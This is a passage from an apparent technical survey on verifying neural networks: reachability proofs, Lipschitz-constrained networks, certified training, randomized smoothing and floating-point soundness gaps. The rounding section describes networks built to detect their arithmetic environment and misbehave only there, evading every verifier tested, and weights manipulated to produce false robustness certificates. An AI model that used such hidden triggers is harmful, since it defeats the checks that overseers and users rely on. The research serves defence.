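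A range of ±0.8 in the latent variables also doesn't correspond to any clear range of conditions. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, use physical quantities such as lighting instead. They train the generator on simulated images labelled with the state and the conditions, so a range of latent values is also a range of conditions. The proof lets the conditions change at every step, so it even covers lighting that jumps between extremes many times a second.

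Their generators are also smaller and more accurate. One with 50,000 parameters had an average error of 0.037 on taxiing images held back from training, compared with 0.041 for the original GAN, which has 2.76 million parameters. On colour road scenes, their generator scored 0.82 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical, and an earlier GAN scored 0.49. All these tests used simulated images. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to a real camera.

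### Closed-loop verification

The taxiing proof is an example of closed-loop verification. A controller's output changes the state of the system, which determines the controller's next input, so checking one decision at a time isn't enough. A closed-loop verifier starts with a set of possible states and bounds the controller's outputs over that set. It then uses the equations of motion to compute a set containing every state that could follow one step later, which becomes the next input region.

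A verifier's overestimate of the range of possible states can grow at every step. Suppose the state x lies between −1 and 1, and the controller subtracts half of x at each step. The true range halves each time. A verifier that bounds the controller's output separately adds a value between −0.5 and 0.5 to x, which gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, its range is about −58 to 58, while the true state is within 0.001 of zero. Treating the controller and the equations of motion as a single function avoids this.

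Dividing the states into cells introduces another error, which Cai and colleagues encountered with an emergency braking system. A network uses generated images to adjust a car's brakes 20 times a second as the car approaches a stationary vehicle. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 100 × 100 cells. In the slowest and most distant cell, the car moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step. That can take it into the next cell, which is 60 centimetres wide, and the verifier must then assume the car could be anywhere in that cell. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the verifier can't rule out a collision with an obstacle almost 60 metres away. The method did not prove any cell safe when it proceeded one step at a time.

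Cai and colleagues therefore joined several steps into one large network before returning to the cells. Joining two steps proved 384 cells safe, and joining three proved 2,669 safe. Simulations found collisions starting from another 3,463, and the remaining 3,868 stayed undecided. Adjusting the brakes only ten times a second cut the undecided share from 38.7 to 7.4 per cent, because the car moves further per step. It also increased the number of unsafe cells by 1.7 per cent, so the controller that was easier to verify was slightly worse.

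In 2026 Akinwande and colleagues settled every cell of the 20-per-second version, using 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found collisions starting from the other 3,464. More than half the proofs needed a backward analysis, which starts from the collision and works out which states could lead to it. Most of the collisions would happen under any controller. Full braking in this model slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so stopping from top speed takes about 57 metres. Even perfect braking would not prevent a collision from about 32 per cent of the state space.

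They have settled more than 80 per cent of the cells so far, using their own generator for colour images. They replaced the benchmark's attention-based vision network with a simpler one because attention is harder to bound.

Controllers that read the state directly are easier to verify. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual comparison of closed-loop verifiers, in which four tools attempted 12 problems whose starting sets are ranges of physical variables. The table gives results for three of the tools on five problems.

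| Problem | Starting set | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control keeps a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead brakes | Gap of 79 to 100 m, each speed known to within 0.2 m/s | Proved in 3.2 s | Proved in 2.9 s | Proved in 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor reaches its target height | Three positions and three velocities, each from −0.4 to 0.4 | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 3,466 s | Undecided |
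| Double pendulum stays within limits for 1 s | Two angles and two angular velocities, each from 1 to 1.3 | Undecided | Proved in 67 s | Proved in 825 s |
| Aeroplane stays within limits for 2 s | Three velocities and three angles, each from 0 to 1 | False | False | False |
| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit while docking | Two positions from 70 to 106, two velocities from −0.28 to 0.28 | Undecided | No result | Undecided |

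Whether a tool can prove a property depends heavily on the size of the starting set. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property once every range was 100 times narrower, and the docking property once the velocity ranges were half as wide. The networks are small, with at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

The results also depend on assumptions about everything outside the network. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, and it found a violation in a single-pendulum problem where the other three proved the property. In an aircraft problem, the pilot can choose among several accelerations after each advisory. The property should hold for every choice, but the tools simplified the problem by fixing a rule for choosing. For one initial climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the property for a pilot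 who always picks the middle acceleration but found a violation for one who always moves closer to the other aircraft.

### Operational design domains

Aviation regulators also ask developers to state the conditions in which a model will work. The 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines these conditions at two levels. The operational domain contains the conditions under which the whole system is designed to function as intended. The operational design domain refines them for the machine learning component, in enough detail to guide the choice of training data and the monitoring of data in operation.

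EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of this guidance for comment until 12 August. The 2024 issue excludes reinforcement learning, the method that produced the braking controller. The proposed issue adds it and also considers operations with no human present. The agency has also proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act.

If a model reads altitude and speed, the ranges in its design domain can serve directly as the input region X. For a camera, "a dry runway in daylight" describes conditions rather than pixel values, so a proof also needs a generator or some other model that turns conditions into images. Writing down the conditions is itself difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that developers get no further guidance on defining these domains and proposes a standard set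 of tables for it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) instead starts from the data and classifies the kinds of data a system can encounter in operation.

### Rejecting inputs at run time

Systems usually handle inputs outside X with a monitor, a separate program that checks each input and hands control to a fallback, such as a pilot or a simpler controller, when the check fails. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* reports a flight test of this approach.

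Someone must also show that the monitor is right, which is easy when X is a box of sensor ranges. The monitor accepts an input only if every reading is between its lower and upper limits, inclusive, which takes at most ten comparisons for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network. Any input that passes this check is in X, so the existing proof shows that the network's output is in Y. For any other input, the fallback takes over.

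Even such a short program must be written carefully. Computers represent the result of an invalid calculation, such as 0/0, by a special value called "not a number", and any ordering comparison with this value is false. A monitor that rejects readings below the lower limit or above the upper limit would therefore let the value through, while one that accepts only readings that are at least the lower limit and at most the upper limit would reject it.

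The objection is much stronger for images. A program can easily check whether a photograph lies in a small ball around a stored one, but almost no new photograph does, so the monitor would reject nearly all of them. Checking whether a generator could have produced the photograph means solving an optimization problem for every image, and an exact match is very unlikely. A neural network trained to recognize unfamiliar images would be more practical, but it is another classifier without a formula for the right answer, so proving it correct is difficult for the same reason. Other instruments can provide a partial check by monitoring the conditions. A light meter can confirm that the lighting is within the range the proof covers, though it can't detect an unexpected skid mark.

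A range check also can't detect a wrong reading that falls within the range, such as a plausible height from a faulty altimeter. The fallback for readings outside the range needs its own safety argument, which is easier to make for a taxiing aircraft that can brake than for one in flight.

If closed-loop verification proves that every reachable state keeps the readings within their ranges, the monitor should never reject a reading, and the fallback should never be needed. If the monitor does reject one, some assumption of the proof was wrong, for example about the starting state, the sensors or the equations of motion.

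## Restricting the model in place of the inputs

A run-time monitor limits which inputs reach a network. Engineers can instead restrict the network itself by designing or training it so that its outputs are easy to bound. A proof may then require only a single run of the network, or may hold for every possible input. These networks usually classify fewer test examples correctly than unrestricted ones.

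### A radius from a margin and a Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant L of a score F limits how fast the score can change: moving the input from x to x′ changes it by at most L‖x′ − x‖. Suppose a classifier predicts one class where F is positive and the other where F is negative. The prediction can't change until the score has reached zero, which is a change of |F(x)|. Therefore

robust radius ≥ |F(x)| / L.

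For a linear classifier, L is the dual norm of the weights and the bound is exact. For other classifiers, the bound may be too small because L describes the steepest part of F, which may be far from x.

With several classes, the margin between the two highest scores replaces F. Suppose the list of scores changes by at most L times the change in the input, with both changes measured in the L2 norm. If one score falls by u while another rises by v, then u² + v² is at most (L‖x′ − x‖)², so the gap between them shrinks by at most √2·L‖x′ − x‖. The radius is then the margin divided by √2·L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of networks built around this formula.

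In the small classifier with two inputs and two ReLUs, the margin at (0.3, 0.4) is 0.8. The margin is steepest where both ReLUs are on, and its gradient there is (1, −3), with an L2 norm of √10 ≈ 3.16. The formula gives a radius of 0.8/3.16 ≈ 0.25, less than half the true radius of 0.57.

Finding L exactly is hard for a large network, but multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound. The L2 constant of an affine layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weights can lengthen a vector. The constant of a ReLU is 1. In the small classifier, the first layer has spectral norm √2 and the weights (−1, 2) that form the margin have norm √5, so the product is √10. This bound is exact because the first layer lengthens every vector by the same factor. Usually the product is larger than L, since one layer may shrink what the previous one stretched. If a layer multiplies two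 numbers by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, the two together leave the numbers unchanged, but the product of their constants is 100.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Leino and colleagues calculated a product on the order of ten million, which makes any certified radius negligible. A large margin doesn't help if the score changes quickly with the input. In a plot by Brau and colleagues, the margin of an ordinary network, ResNet-56, falls from 10.2 at one CIFAR-10 image to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant has a certified radius of 0.24 at the same image.

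### Layers that never stretch distances

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. The best affine layers for this purpose have orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. No layer then shrinks a vector that another could have kept long, and the product bound loses little. Brau and colleagues sort the ways of building such layers by where the restriction enters:

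- In the training loss. A matrix W is orthogonal exactly when WᵀW is the identity matrix, so one can add a penalty that grows with the difference between the two. Training then produces a nearly orthogonal matrix, with no strict limit on L.
- In a formula for the weights. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the network uses W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every θ. For a 2 × 2 matrix, W is a rotation, and its angle is the difference between two entries of θ.
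- In the update rule. Training starts from an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it by a small rotation at each step, so it stays orthogonal apart from rounding.

A ReLU never stretches distances, but it discards information by sending every negative number to 0. A ReLU network can compute |z| as max(0, z) + max(0, −z), using two linear layers with spectral norm √2 each. Multiplying the norms gives a bound of 2, although the Lipschitz constant of |z| is 1. Many networks of this type therefore use the absolute value itself as the nonlinear step, or sort their values in small groups.

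Restricting L doesn't stop a network from representing complicated functions. Brau and colleagues cite a theorem that suitably restricted sorting networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output as closely as desired on a bounded region. A later theorem extends this to 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks in which layers add their results to their inputs. The first theorem restricts the weights through the L-infinity norm, and it isn't obvious that the result carries over to the L2 norm, which most certificates use.

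A network with L = 1 is of little use if its margins are tiny. Multiplying all of an ordinary network's scores by ten raises its margins tenfold, but it also raises L tenfold. With L fixed, the margins can grow only if the decision boundary moves away from the training examples. Training therefore often subtracts about √2·r from the score of the correct class, so that an example counts as correctly classified only if it is robust at radius r.

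Attention layers, the main component of transformers, are harder to restrict. They multiply functions of the input by one another, so their slope grows without limit, like that of x². Replacements with a limited slope exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of other image networks.

### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) describes 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. It compares them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with earlier networks that had 51 to 86 million parameters.

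Image networks usually combine neighbouring pixels by convolution, a weighted sum over a small patch. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution of a single channel, on an image whose opposite edges join up, preserves all distances only if exactly one weight is nonzero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and perhaps reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts. Each layer mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, moves a quarter of them by one pixel (a sixteenth in each of four directions) and undoes the mixing. The layer then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the results. Without the shifts, the network can't relate one pixel to another, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0 to 62.2 per cent.

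The last three columns give the certified accuracy at each L2 radius.

| Images | Parameters | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
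| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | Not reported | Not reported |

A second two-billion-parameter network, trained for an L2 radius of 1 on ImageNet, has an accuracy of 41.0 per cent and a certified accuracy of 22.4 per cent. The best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison has a certified accuracy of 14.2 per cent at that radius. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers have been above 80 per cent accuracy for years, so the loss of accuracy is still large.

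The radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and an L2 radius of 36/255 allows one of them to change by 36 brightness levels, or all of them by about 0.65 of a level. An L-infinity radius of 2/255 allows every number to change by two levels, so the total change can be about three times as large in L2 distance.

Extra parameters alone raise ordinary accuracy but can lower certified accuracy, as the first two rows show at the larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small training set. When they added images from a generative model, the 256-million-parameter network's ordinary accuracy rose from 85.0 to 88.2 per cent, and its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose from 73.2 to 79.2 per cent. Brau and colleagues report a study in which doubling the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

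Accuracy and certified accuracy have risen together over five years. At 36/255 on CIFAR-10, without generated images, Leino and colleagues' 2021 network had an accuracy of 77.0 per cent and a certified accuracy of 58.4 per cent. The figures were 78.5 and 64.4 for a 2022 network, 81.6 and 70.6 for a 2025 network, and later 85.0 and 73.2 for LipNeXt.

### Training on the verifier's bound

Certified training keeps an ordinary ReLU architecture and puts a verifier's bound into the training loss. For each training image, the program computes interval bounds over the ball around it, which give a lower bound on the correct class's margin over each other class. It then calculates the loss as if the margins were that low and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

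Restricting the model can make it easier to verify without changing what it computes. For example, interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for the network Baader and colleagues use to compute the value of a logical variable, but not for the equivalent part of the clause-counting network. Certified training favours Baader and colleagues' version, while nothing in ordinary training favours either.

One would expect tighter bounds than intervals to produce better networks, but they consistently produce worse ones. A proposed explanation is that they make the loss less smooth and so harder to minimise. Training on intervals alone has its own drawback: it restricts the weights so much that accuracy suffers. Most current methods therefore mix two losses,

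(1 − α) × loss at an altered image found by an attack + α × loss from the interval bounds,

with a small α. The mixture is no longer an upper bound on the worst loss. The final certificates are still sound, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replace the first loss with one that rewards the network for imitating a teacher. The teacher has the same architecture but has undergone only adversarial training, which means training on the altered images that an attack finds. This allows a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, with L-infinity radii:

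| Radius | Training | Accuracy | Withstood the attacks | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial (teacher) | 88.67% | 72.41% | None of 10 images |
| 2/255 | Certified (student) | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial (teacher) | 73.55% | 41.99% | None of 10 images |
| 8/255 | Certified (student) | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

Making robustness provable lowered accuracy by 9.5 points at the smaller radius and almost 20 at the larger. Melis and colleagues tried to verify only the first ten images for each teacher, with 1,000 seconds per image, and report each teacher's certified accuracy as approximately zero. Ten failures are weak evidence for that figure, since they would not be surprising even if the verifier could prove a fifth of all images. Far fewer images remain undecided for the students, whose certified accuracy at 8/255 is within one point of the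 share of images that withstood the attacks.

Other networks balance accuracy and certified accuracy differently. At 2/255, the CNN-7 in Ladner and colleagues' contest report beats the student by 4.3 points in accuracy and about one point in certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that comparing single networks is misleading for this reason. They searched the training settings of four methods, running 300 trials per method on each problem, and compared the best combinations of accuracy and certified accuracy. At 2/255, newer methods were better, and several did better than their inventors had reported. At 8/255, the differences were small, and even the oldest method produced some of the best combinations.

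Published results show the same stagnation. Plain interval training, which dates from 2019, reaches a certified accuracy of 35.28 per cent at 8/255 when carefully tuned, only half a point below the 2026 student. SortNet, a network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, has the best figure in Melis and colleagues' comparison, at 40.39 per cent.

Kaulen and colleagues also criticise the common practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test set. When they chose the settings on separate images for CIFAR-10, every method did worse, so published figures overstate performance on new images. Cutting the verifier's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 left the set of best combinations unchanged, and verifiers prove most of what they can about these networks quickly.

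### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing averages the output of any classifier h over noise to produce a score with a limited slope. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the input. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that h is most likely to return for the noisy input.

Let p be the probability that h returns class A on a noisy copy of x, and suppose that p is above ½. To find a robust radius for g, we ask how far this probability can fall when the input moves by δ. We know nothing about the set of points where h returns A except that it has probability p under noise centred at x, so we look for the worst such set:

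1. At a point z, the density of noise centred at x + δ divided by the density of noise centred at x is exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²). This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ.
2. The probability falls the most if the set consists of the points with the lowest ratios. Exchanging any of them for points with higher ratios, while keeping the total at x equal to p, would raise the probability at x + δ. The worst set is therefore everything on one side of a hyperplane at right angles to δ.
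3. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. For the set to have probability p at x, the hyperplane must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.
4. Moving the noise towards the hyperplane by ‖δ‖ reduces the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). This is above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

Hence, in the L2 norm,

robust radius of g at x ≥ σΦ⁻¹(p).

The worst case for h is a linear classifier whose boundary is exactly that far away. Smoothing doesn't change a linear classifier's predictions, because the noise is equally likely to push the score up or down. The formula therefore gives the true radius for linear classifiers. For other classifiers, g may be robust at a larger radius, but knowing p alone isn't enough to prove it. Brau and colleagues express the same result as a bound on slope. For any h, the Lipschitz constant of Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of x, is at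 most 1/σ.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so a program estimates it by sampling. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), the program uses 100 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image to choose a class and 10,000 more to calculate a lower limit for p. This limit exceeds p with a probability of at most 0.001. If the limit is below 50 per cent, the classifier abstains. With σ = 0.25, a certificate at radius 0.25 requires a limit of at least 84.1 per cent. If all 10,000 copies get the same class, the limit is still only 99.93 per cent and the certified radius is 0.80. Ten times as many copies would raise the maximum radius to 0.95.

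The certificate is therefore probabilistic. Among 10,000 certified images, up to ten or so could have a radius that the true value of p doesn't justify. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable where security is critical. Accepting smaller radii or taking more samples makes errors rarer, but sampling is already slow. In Leino and colleagues' measurements, smoothing took about ten hours to certify the CIFAR-10 test set, while their Lipschitz network took 0.4 seconds.

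The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier g, not the original classifier h, so someone who certifies g and then deploys h to save time has no guarantee. In operation, g takes a vote over random samples, and a close vote can occasionally give the wrong class.

The noise lowers accuracy. With σ = 0.25, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical L2 length of 13.9, about 17 times the largest radius that 10,000 samples can certify. The original classifier has to recognise pictures through that much noise, so people usually train it on noisy images. In Leino and colleagues' comparison, smoothing was 74.1 per cent accurate, against 85.7 for an ordinary network, and certified 64.2 per cent at a radius of 36/255.

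### Properties that hold for every input

A Lipschitz constant holds over the whole input space, but each certificate above applies to only one image. Other restrictions on the model give global guarantees about its predictions or scores, though "global" means something different in each case.

For example, suppose each feature in a malware classifier measures how much of something a file contains, and the malware score is monotone, meaning that it never falls when a feature increases. An attacker then can't disguise a malicious file by adding harmless content. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) cites a malware classifier that other researchers trained to be monotone as a defence against such additions. The guarantee holds for all possible feature values, including combinations that no real file has. An attacker can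 still remove or rewrite parts of the file, but that takes more effort and may break the malware.

A designer can make a ReLU network monotone by allowing only non-negative weights. A sum of non-decreasing functions with non-negative weights is also non-decreasing, and so is the ReLU of a non-decreasing function. The proof needs no search and no limits on the inputs.

Chen and colleagues built classifiers with a wider range of global properties. Each classifier is a list of rules, and each rule compares some features with thresholds and adds a fixed number to the score if all the comparisons hold. One classifier detects websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers. One of its rules subtracts 1.99 from the score if a page doesn't use WebAssembly, a format for fast code, and runs at most one background process.

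The score depends only on which comparisons hold, so there are finitely many cases even though the inputs are unbounded. The verifier uses one 0/1 variable for each comparison on x and another for the same comparison on x′. It then uses integer programming to search for a pair that violates the property. If it finds one, the training program adds a constraint on the rules that excludes this violation, retrains the model and calls the verifier again. Any classifier this loop produces has the required properties, but the loop can also end without producing one.

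The next table lists the properties for a detector of Twitter spam accounts, followed by Leino and colleagues' definition for classifiers that may refuse to answer. Low-cost features are those a spammer can easily change, such as the number of tweets.

| Property | For every pair x, x′ such that | The proof guarantees that |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | only one chosen feature differs, and it is higher in x′ | x′ scores at least as high as x (at most as high for the account's age or number of followers) |
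| Stability | only one low-cost feature differs, by any amount | the scores differ by at most 8 |
| High confidence | x is spam with at least 98% confidence, and only one low-cost feature differs | x′ is still classified as spam |
| Redundancy | x is spam with at least 98% confidence, and the changes leave one of two groups of low-cost features untouched | x′ is still classified as spam |
| Small neighbourhood | no feature differs by more than a tenth of its standard deviation | the scores differ by at most 5 |
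| Robustness with refusal | the distance between them is at most r | they get the same class, or the classifier refuses at least one |

None of these properties requires every two nearby inputs to get the same class, which would be impossible. The high-confidence property allows a boundary between classes. A confidence of 98 per cent corresponds to a score of 3.89, and the boundary is at 0, so it is enough to prove that the permitted change never lowers the score by more than 3.89. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) allows a boundary by letting a tie count as either class. In its one-input example, the two scores are equal on a strip of width 1 between the classes, and the paper calls such functions very artificial.

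Leino and colleagues add a refusal class to the network. For each rival to the leading class, they add the rival's score to the most it could gain on the leading class within a chosen radius, according to the Lipschitz constants. The highest total becomes the refusal score. If it beats the leading class's score, the network gives no answer. Otherwise, no rival can overtake the leading class within the radius. This guarantee holds across the whole input space, but it doesn't limit how often the network refuses. Training counts refusal as a wrong answer, so it rewards correct predictions with large enough margins. With a radius of 36/255, the underlying CIFAR-10 network classified 77.0 per cent of test images correctly, and the version with refusals classified 58.4 per cent correctly.

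On the Twitter data, the loss in performance from a global guarantee depended strongly on the model. XGBoost, listed in the table, is a widely used program that adds up the outputs of many decision trees.

| Model | Proved properties | Spam accounts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | None | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Linear, non-negative weights | Monotonicity, small neighbourhood | 70.1% | 2.4% |
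| ReLU network, non-negative weights | Monotonicity | 78.3% | 2.5% |
| XGBoost, monotone version | Monotonicity | 86.7% | 2.7% |
| Rules of Chen and colleagues | All five | 81.6% | 2.4% |

Requiring monotonicity lowered detection by 17 points in a linear model and hardly at all in the tree model. Requiring all five properties together lowered detection by 5.4 points. The rule-based models took a median of 29 hours to train on this data, compared with a minute for ordinary XGBoost.

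These proofs are about the model's features and don't establish what it costs spammers to change them. Chen and colleagues decided which features are expensive to change partly from prices on an underground forum, where accounts with names of at most four characters sold for $1,598 on average and longer ones for $298. If the prices changed, the proofs would still be valid, but they might no longer rule out the cheapest attacks.

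### Must an accurate model be hard to verify?

The losses in accuracy suggest that a model simple enough to verify can't be accurate on difficult tasks. The NP-hardness theorems don't prove this, because they show only that some networks are hard to verify, and a designer needs just one accurate network that is easy to verify.

By contrast, Leino and colleagues prove that if a classifier's local Lipschitz constants are small enough to prove robustness at radius r on a finite set of points, then another function makes the same predictions on those points and has a single global constant small enough to prove robustness at r for all of them. This function's score grows steadily with the distance from a boundary placed midway between points of different classes. Labeling well-separated data correctly therefore never requires a steep score. However, the theorem doesn't show that training can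 find such a function, that the product of the layers' constants would show that its slope is small, or that it would classify new images correctly.

In some experiments, the restricted model performed nearly as well as an unrestricted one, or better. The monotone version of XGBoost detected almost as much spam as the ordinary version. The largest LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10 classifies 92.7 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 88.67 per cent for the adversarially trained teacher, and needs only one run to produce each certificate. But it also had generated training images and many more parameters, so the restriction may still have reduced its accuracy.

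The evidence for the pessimistic view is strongest at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, where the certified student was almost 20 points less accurate than its teacher. Much of that difference consists of correct answers that an attack could change. Attacks could flip 31.6 points of the teacher's 73.55 per cent accuracy, but at most 17.9 points of the student's 53.69 per cent, because the rest was proved robust. The student's robust accuracy is therefore at most 6.2 points below the teacher's. Someone who needs predictions that withstand an attacker loses much less from requiring proofs than the drop in ordinary accuracy suggests, while someone who mainly needs correct answers on unaltered photographs loses the full 20 points. It is unknown how much of that loss better training, more data or tighter bounds could recover.

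## How far the proofs reach in running software and language models

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers. The software that runs the network rounds almost every result, so it computes a slightly different function, and a proof about the real-number function doesn't automatically apply to the software. A more basic problem with language models is that nobody has a formula for which replies are acceptable.

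### How rounding defeats a certificate

Single precision, a common number format for networks, keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent 2²⁴ (16,777,216) and 2²⁴ + 2, but no number between them. Consider a classifier with one input x between 0 and 2:

score of class A = (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴
score of class B = 0.5

In exact arithmetic, the score of A is simply x. Its slope is 1, so at x = 1.1 the margin of 0.6 gives a robust radius of 0.6. In single precision, x + 2²⁴ has to round to one of the two neighbouring numbers:

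| x | Exact score of A | Score of A in single precision | Class the program predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | B |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | B |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 2 | A |

The program assigns different classes to x = 1 and x = 1.1, although the distance between them is well within the certified radius. Its score jumps from 0 to 2 just above x = 1, so two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still have scores that differ by 2. The program therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, even though the exact function does.

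Trained networks seldom contain such large numbers, and small rounding errors matter only where the margin is almost zero. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed how an attacker can find such inputs. They darkened an image until MIPVerify, a complete verifier, could only just prove it robust. They then used the verifier to find the lowest-margin image in the surrounding ball, and randomly changed its pixels by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ until the program's rounding errors changed the class. The attack worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with five implementations of the same convolution, each with different rounding errors.

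*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) points out that these attacks start from altered images, not the test images themselves. It proposes calculating certified radii with interval arithmetic to account for rounding in the certifier. But the deployed network also rounds, and its errors depend on the order of its additions. In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic in the second order computes the range 1 to 1, which is correct for real numbers but excludes the 0 returned by a program that adds in the first order.

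Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call such a verifier theoretically sound but not practically sound. Parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order on each run, so one input can produce different outputs. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and misbehave only in a chosen environment. Every verifier they tested missed these backdoors. A more precise verifier wouldn't help, because it would still analyze the theoretical network. The paper mentions fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors are easier to bound, as a possible solution.

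### Certifiers with proofs of their own

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs too. Most of the tools in the 2026 contest made at least one mistake. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a certifier whose code comes with a proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The certifier checks each output's margin against a Lipschitz bound. This test is simple enough to make a full proof of the code practical.

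The certifier uses exact fractions, so its own calculations never round. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) showed that its certificates can still be false for networks that run in single precision. For each of three ordinary image networks, Murray collected 30 false certificates at L2 radii of roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are too small to matter in practice. At the radii people use, such as 0.3 for MNIST, a search around the certified test images found no false certificates.

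An attacker who controls the weights can do much better. Murray added a large number to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer, much as the small example adds and subtracts 2²⁴. Biases don't affect the Lipschitz constants, so the certifier did not detect the change. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent.

| Images | Number added | False certificates found at the usual radius | Share of certified images |
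|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 million | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 3 million | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 370 | 7.9% |

The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss some. At ordinary radii, rounding poses little risk to someone who certifies a network they trained themselves, but it is a concern when the network comes from a stranger.

Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact function and adds a separate allowance for rounding anywhere in the ball. In the small example, rounding can move the score of A by up to 1 at each of the two inputs being compared, or 2 in total. The computed margin at x = 1.1 is only 1.5, so the new test does not certify any radius. On real networks, the test rejected every certificate that a counterexample had refuted and took milliseconds per image. It lost little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where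 extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. Murray proved the method correct in the proof checker Rocq, but the program that runs it is a separate, unproven Python implementation.

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. Earlier verification contests accepted inputs slightly outside X. If a property held for x up to 1 but failed at 1.00001, one tool could prove it and another refute it, and the judges might have to accept both answers. Ladner and colleagues changed this rule in 2026. The input must now lie exactly in X, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software. If the output breaks the specification, any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output comes within 10⁻⁴ of breaking it, the counterexample earns full points but doesn't count against tools that reported a proof. The organisers acknowledge that other software could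 still lead to a different verdict on borderline cases.

### Input and output sets for text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It returns a probability for each possible next token, and a program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, a finite number but too many to check one by one. Limiting a proof to prompts that differ only slightly from a given one doesn't solve the problem, because adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

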